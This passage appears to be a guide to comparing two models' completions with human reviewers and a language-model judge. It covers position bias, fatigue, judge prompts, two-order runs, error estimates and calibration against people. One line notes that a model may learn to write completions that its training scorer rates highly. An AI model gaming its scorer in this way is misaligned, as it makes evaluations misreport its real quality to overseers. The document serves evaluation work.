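Order on the page matters because the first completion can set the standard for the second, or the second can be fresher in the memory. Itzhak and colleagues randomised the order for half of their human assignments to reduce this bias. With Model B first in exactly half the pairs, as in the running example, a habit of choosing Response 1 mostly pulls the result towards an even split. Suppose Model B deserves 80% of the decided pairs, but the reviewer simply picks Response 1 on 30% of them. Model B's expected share is then

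0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%

A reviewer can check for position bias by counting how often Response 1 won, whichever model wrote it. If it won, say, 13 of the 15 pairs that weren't ties, the reviewer should judge every pair again after a week or so with the order reversed, and question any verdict that changes.

Tired reviewers read less closely and rely more on what they can see at a glance. *compar:IA* warns that some voters may not read both responses carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead. Tiredness can therefore strengthen the other biases as well as cause mistakes. Petrova and colleagues had a language model flag single-word messages and repeated pasting, and removed participants after three warnings, which affected fewer than 1.6% of them. Because this check covers only what participants write, it doesn't detect careless reading.

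The reviewer can put the pairs in random order, pause after every five or so, and note the time of each verdict. If the last ten pairs have shorter notes, more ties or a stronger link between verdict and completion length than the first ten, tiredness is a likely cause. Judging three early pairs again at the end of the session, without looking at the old notes, is a more direct test.

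## Using a language model as a second reviewer

Many checks for shared biases need a fresh reading of the same pair, perhaps in reverse order or with one completion shortened. People get tired of this work and remember what they decided last time. A judge model has neither problem, so it can take over much of the rereading if its verdicts are reliable enough.

### What a judge model adds

The most obvious advantage of using a judge model is that it can cover more prompts. When the true win rate is 60%, a comparison needs about 350 prompts, which would take a reviewer 29 hours at five minutes a pair. A judge model could read every pair twice in far less time.

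A judge model can also apply an amended criterion with no record of its earlier verdicts. The developer should note the judge's exact version, temperature and full instructions, because changing any of them could alter the verdicts.

The judge gives a second verdict on each of the original 20 pairs. Where it differs from the reviewer's, the reviewer can reread the pair and look for a mistake in the verdict or a gap in the criterion. The reviewer should also reread a few randomly chosen pairs on which they agreed. Otherwise every correction will move the reviewer's verdicts towards the judge's, and any mistakes they share will remain.

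### Writing the judge's instructions

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, used a language model as a judge for a task close to the developer's. They trained models to draft a response, criticise it against a list of principles supplied with each request, called a constitution, and revise it if necessary. They tested the models on principles that hadn't appeared in training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained models' responses with those of untrained models.

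The judge received the constitution, the user's request and the two responses. It had to consider only how well each response conformed to the constitution. Length, fluency and general helpfulness counted only if the constitution called for them. The judge had to discuss each response briefly before deciding, and could call a tie if the two conformed about equally well. It gave its decision on the last line, in fixed wording that a program could read.

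For the running example, the instructions might be:

> Compare the two responses only by the criterion below. Give no credit for length, formatting, style or general helpfulness. For each of P2, P1 and P3, quote the most relevant passage from each response, then say which response fits better or that there is no difference. Apply the order of priority in the criterion. If no preference separates the responses, choose a tie. End with one line that says "Response 1", "Response 2" or "Tie".

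The prompt should then give the criterion word for word, so that the judge and the human reviewers work from the same text. It is better to leave out the developer's two example pairs, because the judge could infer a rule about length from them that the criterion excludes.

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so asking for the reasons first lets them affect the verdict instead of only justifying it afterwards. The reasons also let the reviewer see whether the judge gave credit for an empty disclaimer or counted "drink responsibly" as moral advice. But a plausible reason doesn't prove that it produced the verdict.

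The wording around the criterion may need some trial and error. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) first gave a judge the instructions they had written for human annotators. Its ratings of content correlated with people's at 0.36, and at 0.40 when they used prompts written for the judge. The difference is small, but it suggests that instructions that work for people aren't necessarily the best for a model. The developer should try different wordings on pairs that won't be part of the count.

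Telling a judge to ignore length doesn't guarantee that it will, so its tally needs the same length check as the reviewer's. The final responses of Bell and colleagues' trained models were, on average, about twice as long as those of untrained models that were also told to criticise and revise their drafts, so the researchers looked separately at pairs in which both models had revised and the trained model's response was no longer than the other. For the three models with enough such pairs, the trained model's win rate fell from 82.9% to 75.8%, from 76.9% to 73.1%, and from 55.0% to 45.2%. The samples were too small to show that length caused the falls, but all three were in the direction that length bias would predict.

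The judge should also report violations separately from the winner. Bell and colleagues had a model rate each response on every principle from 1 to 5, and counted a 1 or 2 as a violation. One trained model, based on Qwen, won 82.2% of its comparisons with the untrained version that revised its drafts, yet its violation rate was no lower. It evidently did better in other ways, which might not matter to a developer worried about violations.

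The judge should not be either of the models under comparison and, if possible, should not be closely related to either. A model that scored completions during Model B's training is also a poor choice, because Model B may have learned to write completions that that model scores highly. Bell and colleagues chose Claude for their evaluation partly because GPT models had been the judges in training.

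### Running both orders

A human reviewer usually sees each pair in one order. A judge can see it in both, with Model B's completion as Response 1 the first time and as Response 2 the second. The two runs must be separate, so that the first answer can't influence the second. The developer then combines the answers:

| Judge's choice with B first | Judge's choice with B second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
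| Response 1 | Response 2 | Win |
| Response 2 | Response 1 | Loss |
| Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Response 1 | Response 1 | Tie, marked "orders conflict" |
| Response 2 | Response 2 | Tie, marked "orders conflict" |
| Tie in one order only | A winner in the other | Tie, marked "undecided" |

A win or a loss counts only when the judge prefers the same completion in both orders. If most conflicts between the orders come from choosing Response 1 both times, the judge favours whichever completion comes first. If the conflicts are split evenly between choosing Response 1 twice and choosing Response 2 twice, the judge is probably just inconsistent on close pairs.

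### Estimating the judge's error without an answer key

The share of conflicts also gives a rough idea of how often the judge goes wrong. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, supposes that one text in each pair is truly better and that a judge picks the wrong one with probability ε, whichever comes first. If the two runs go wrong independently, the possible outcomes are:

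- Both orders are right: (1 − ε)²
- The orders conflict: 2ε(1 − ε)
- Both orders are wrong: ε²

If the model judges each pair in both orders and errs 10% of the time, independently in each order, both verdicts would be right on 81% of pairs, one would be wrong on 18%, and both would be wrong on 1%. Counting only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree would reduce the share of wrong verdicts from 10% to about 1.2%, but would leave 18% of the pairs without a winner.

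If c is the share of pairs on which the orders conflict, the second formula can be solved for the error rate:

ε = (1 − √(1 − 2c)) / 2

A judge whose orders conflict on 32% of pairs would have an error rate of 20%.

Li's own method scores each text in a collection by its wins minus its losses against all the others. If the judge made no errors, N texts would score N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to 1 − N. Errors move the scores away from this sequence, and simulations show which error rate would produce a deviation as large as the observed one.

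The method can also allow for an error rate that depends on whether the better text comes first or second. Because Li averages the answers from the two orders, separating the two rates takes repeated runs, with more in one order than in the other. Across six models and five kinds of text, the two rates were generally similar. Position therefore seems to have mattered little in that experiment, but a developer still needs to check this for their own judge and completions.

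These estimates measure inconsistency, which is only part of what a developer means by error. Some of Li's texts were paragraphs of made-up words, so it is hard to see which choice would be right. Li's judges also couldn't call a tie, so two equally good texts could produce a conflict without any mistake. More seriously, a judge that misreads P3 will misread it in both orders. Its two answers will agree, and the formula will count that agreement as evidence of a low error rate.

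### Judges are least reliable on close pairs

To find errors that a language model judge repeats, you have to compare its verdicts with people's. Bell and colleagues asked 162 people to compare five pairs each, using the same principles as the judge. On general, financial and medical principles, the judge agreed with the most common human choice on 73% to 79% of pairs. Individual people agreed with the most common choice among the others 52% to 73% of the time, so the judge appears to have matched the most common choice at least as often as a typical person.

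The averages combine an easy comparison with a difficult one. In the easy one, the trained model faced an untrained model that simply had the principles in its instructions. In the difficult one, the untrained model also criticised and revised its draft. The judge's agreement with the most common human choice was:

| Principles | Easy comparison | Difficult comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General | 96.6% | 60.7% |
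| Financial | 100% | 46.7% |
| Medical | 89.5% | 55.6% |

The drop is large, though each figure in the last column comes from fewer than 30 pairs and has a wide margin of error. In the difficult comparison on general principles, the trained model's win rate by people's majority choices was 76.8%, counting each tie as half a win. A judge that always chose the trained model, without reading the completions, might have matched people about as often as Claude did.

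The judge also favoured the trained model more often than people did, in 91.3% of comparisons against 85.3%, when each pair had one majority verdict. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be slightly biased, although the margins of error overlap. The gap was wider when every person's vote counted separately, with the trained model winning 90.7% of the judge's votes and 76.0% of people's in the comparisons on general principles.

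UPHELD, the collection of conversations that Subasic and colleagues built, shows a similar pattern. Professional scriptwriters wrote the conversations, and language models then wrote alternative versions of individual turns. Five people rated each alternative, partly on whether it conveyed the same information as the original. A judge answered a similar question with yes or no. Its agreement with the most common human rating depended on how many people had given that rating:

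| People who gave the most common rating | Judge's agreement with it |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| All 5 | 0.93 |

The 0.93 figure doesn't predict how well a judge would do on the running example, because the judge here was comparing a turn with a reference text, not deciding which of two completions fitted a set of preferences. A yes-or-no answer can also be right by luck about half the time. The difference between the rows is the useful finding, because a judge does best on the items that people find easy, and a reviewer needs the least help with those.

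### Naming a winner when people are split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that judge models consistently picked a winner even when human annotators disagreed about which response was better. This makes a low rate of agreement more of a problem, because a firm verdict from a judge, or the same verdict in both orders, is no sign that people would agree with it.

A language model reviewer can be unfair to a model whose developer has chosen a cautious policy. Some developers want a model to refuse if any user would think it should, or to ask a question when a request is ambiguous. People disagree about such responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that language model judges marked them down. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to identify divisive prompts and remove them from benchmarks.

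Removing divisive pairs makes sense for a general benchmark, which has no stated preferences to settle disagreements. The developer in the running example has stated preferences, and a divisive pair may show where they need clarifying. For example, a completion that only asks "Which Rochester do you mean?" gives no answer, so it would do badly on P1 whether a person or a model applied the criterion. The developer should keep the pair and decide whether a clarifying question should count as an answer.

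### Rankings can be right when single verdicts are not

The evidence is more encouraging when a judge's verdicts are combined to rank many models. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five benchmarks with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write their own answers. A judge then compared two answers to each question, without seeing the answer key, and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. From these choices, they used the Bradley–Terry model to rank 10 to 27 language models on each benchmark.

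On four of the benchmarks, the ranking closely matched the order of the models' actual accuracy. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was above 0.9, and only 6% to 9% of the pairs of models were in the wrong order. The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of difficult factual questions, and the judge got only 4.9% of them right. Its comparisons put 20% of the pairs in the wrong order, and this rose to 38.2% when it marked each answer separately as right or wrong. A weak judge can apparently recognise the better of two answers more reliably than it can tell whether either is correct.

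In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to go by something else. Remeli and Hardt identified one influence, which they call echo, where some models fail to stop after the final answer and repeat themselves. In an experiment on 500 pairs, they added three repetitions of the question and answer to one of the two texts. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the judge chose Response 1 65% of the time without added repetition, 29% when Response 1 contained the repetition, and 81% when Response 2 did. When only one answer was right, repetition had no clear effect.

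It is reasonable for a judge to dislike repetition, and in these benchmarks it helped the ranking because the less accurate models tended to repeat themselves more. But P1, P2 and P3 don't cover repetition, so if Model A sometimes fails to stop, a judge may give Model B wins on pairs that should be ties. The developer can test for this by deleting the repeated text and running the judge again.

The result also depends on conditions that the running example lacks. Remeli and Hardt collected between about 5,000 and 115,000 comparisons per benchmark, enough for many errors to cancel out, and left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. All the questions had correct answers, and they don't claim that the finding extends to open-ended requests. The plain-language summary of *Correct Looks Better* adds that such systems need more work to make them hard to trick.

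### Does a judge model remove subjectivity?

Using a language model as a second reviewer doesn't eliminate subjectivity, although it does remove some of its sources. Unlike a tired reviewer, the model reads the 300th pair as closely as the first. It also has no stake in the training and, at a low temperature, will usually give the same verdict if it judges the pair again. But a repeatable verdict can still be a matter of taste, as it would be if one opinionated person judged all 350 pairs.

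Judges also differ in what they favour, as the experiments with the Model Spec and in *JudgeProfile* showed, so the developer's choice of whose reading to use is subjective. Using three judges from different makers makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but models that learned from similar human choices may share a bias toward length or a confident tone.

Calling a judge objective is most justified when the preference leaves almost nothing to interpret. P1 comes close, since the judge only has to find the first sentence and see whether it answers the question. P2 leaves much more to interpret, because the judge has to know whether a claim is really in doubt.

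### Checking the judge against people first

Before using a judge's count, the developer should have at least two people judge a random sample of the same pairs. They should work from the written criterion, blind and independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer can then compare the judge's agreement with each person to the people's agreement with each other. This is fairer than expecting perfect agreement, as the comparison between GDPval's automated grader and its experts showed.

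The sample needs to be larger than 20 pairs. Even with 50 pairs, if the judge agrees with a person on 40, the 95% Wilson interval for the agreement rate runs from 67% to 89%. The developer should also set the lowest acceptable agreement rate before the check. If the judge's instructions change afterwards, the developer should check it again on new pairs.

Agreement alone won't show whether the judge favours one model. For that, the developer should compare the scores that people and the judge give Model B on the sample. Suppose that a judge gives Model B 70% on 350 prompts, with ties as half a win. On a random sample of 100 of them, it gives Model B 72%, but people give it only 64%. The judge is 8 points too generous on the sample, so a corrected score for all 350 is

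70% + (64% − 72%) = 62%

The correction is uncertain. If the difference between the two scores on a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin on the average difference is 1.96 × 0.4/√100, or about 8 points. The extra prompts probably make the estimate more precise than 100 human verdicts alone would, but it is still much less precise than 350 verdicts from an error-free judge. The developer should report the judge's original score, the people's score on the sample and the corrected score.

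Bell and colleagues' judge failed such a check on legal principles. They had tested their models with the full list of 53 principles and with a shorter list of 12 for the human study. Against the untrained model with simple instructions, one trained model scored 48.7% with the full list and 15.8% with the short one. The models' responses also changed with the list, so the judge may not have caused the whole difference. But on legal pairs, the trained model that people saw scored 84.4% by their majority choices and 64.1% by the judge's. The researchers decided they couldn't rely on the judge for legal principles and moved those results to an appendix.

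That decision also removed some of the trained models' weakest scores from the main results, which is a good reason to decide beforehand what to do if a judge fails. If the judge failed in the running example, the developer could leave its verdicts out of the count and use them only to choose which pairs the reviewers should reread.
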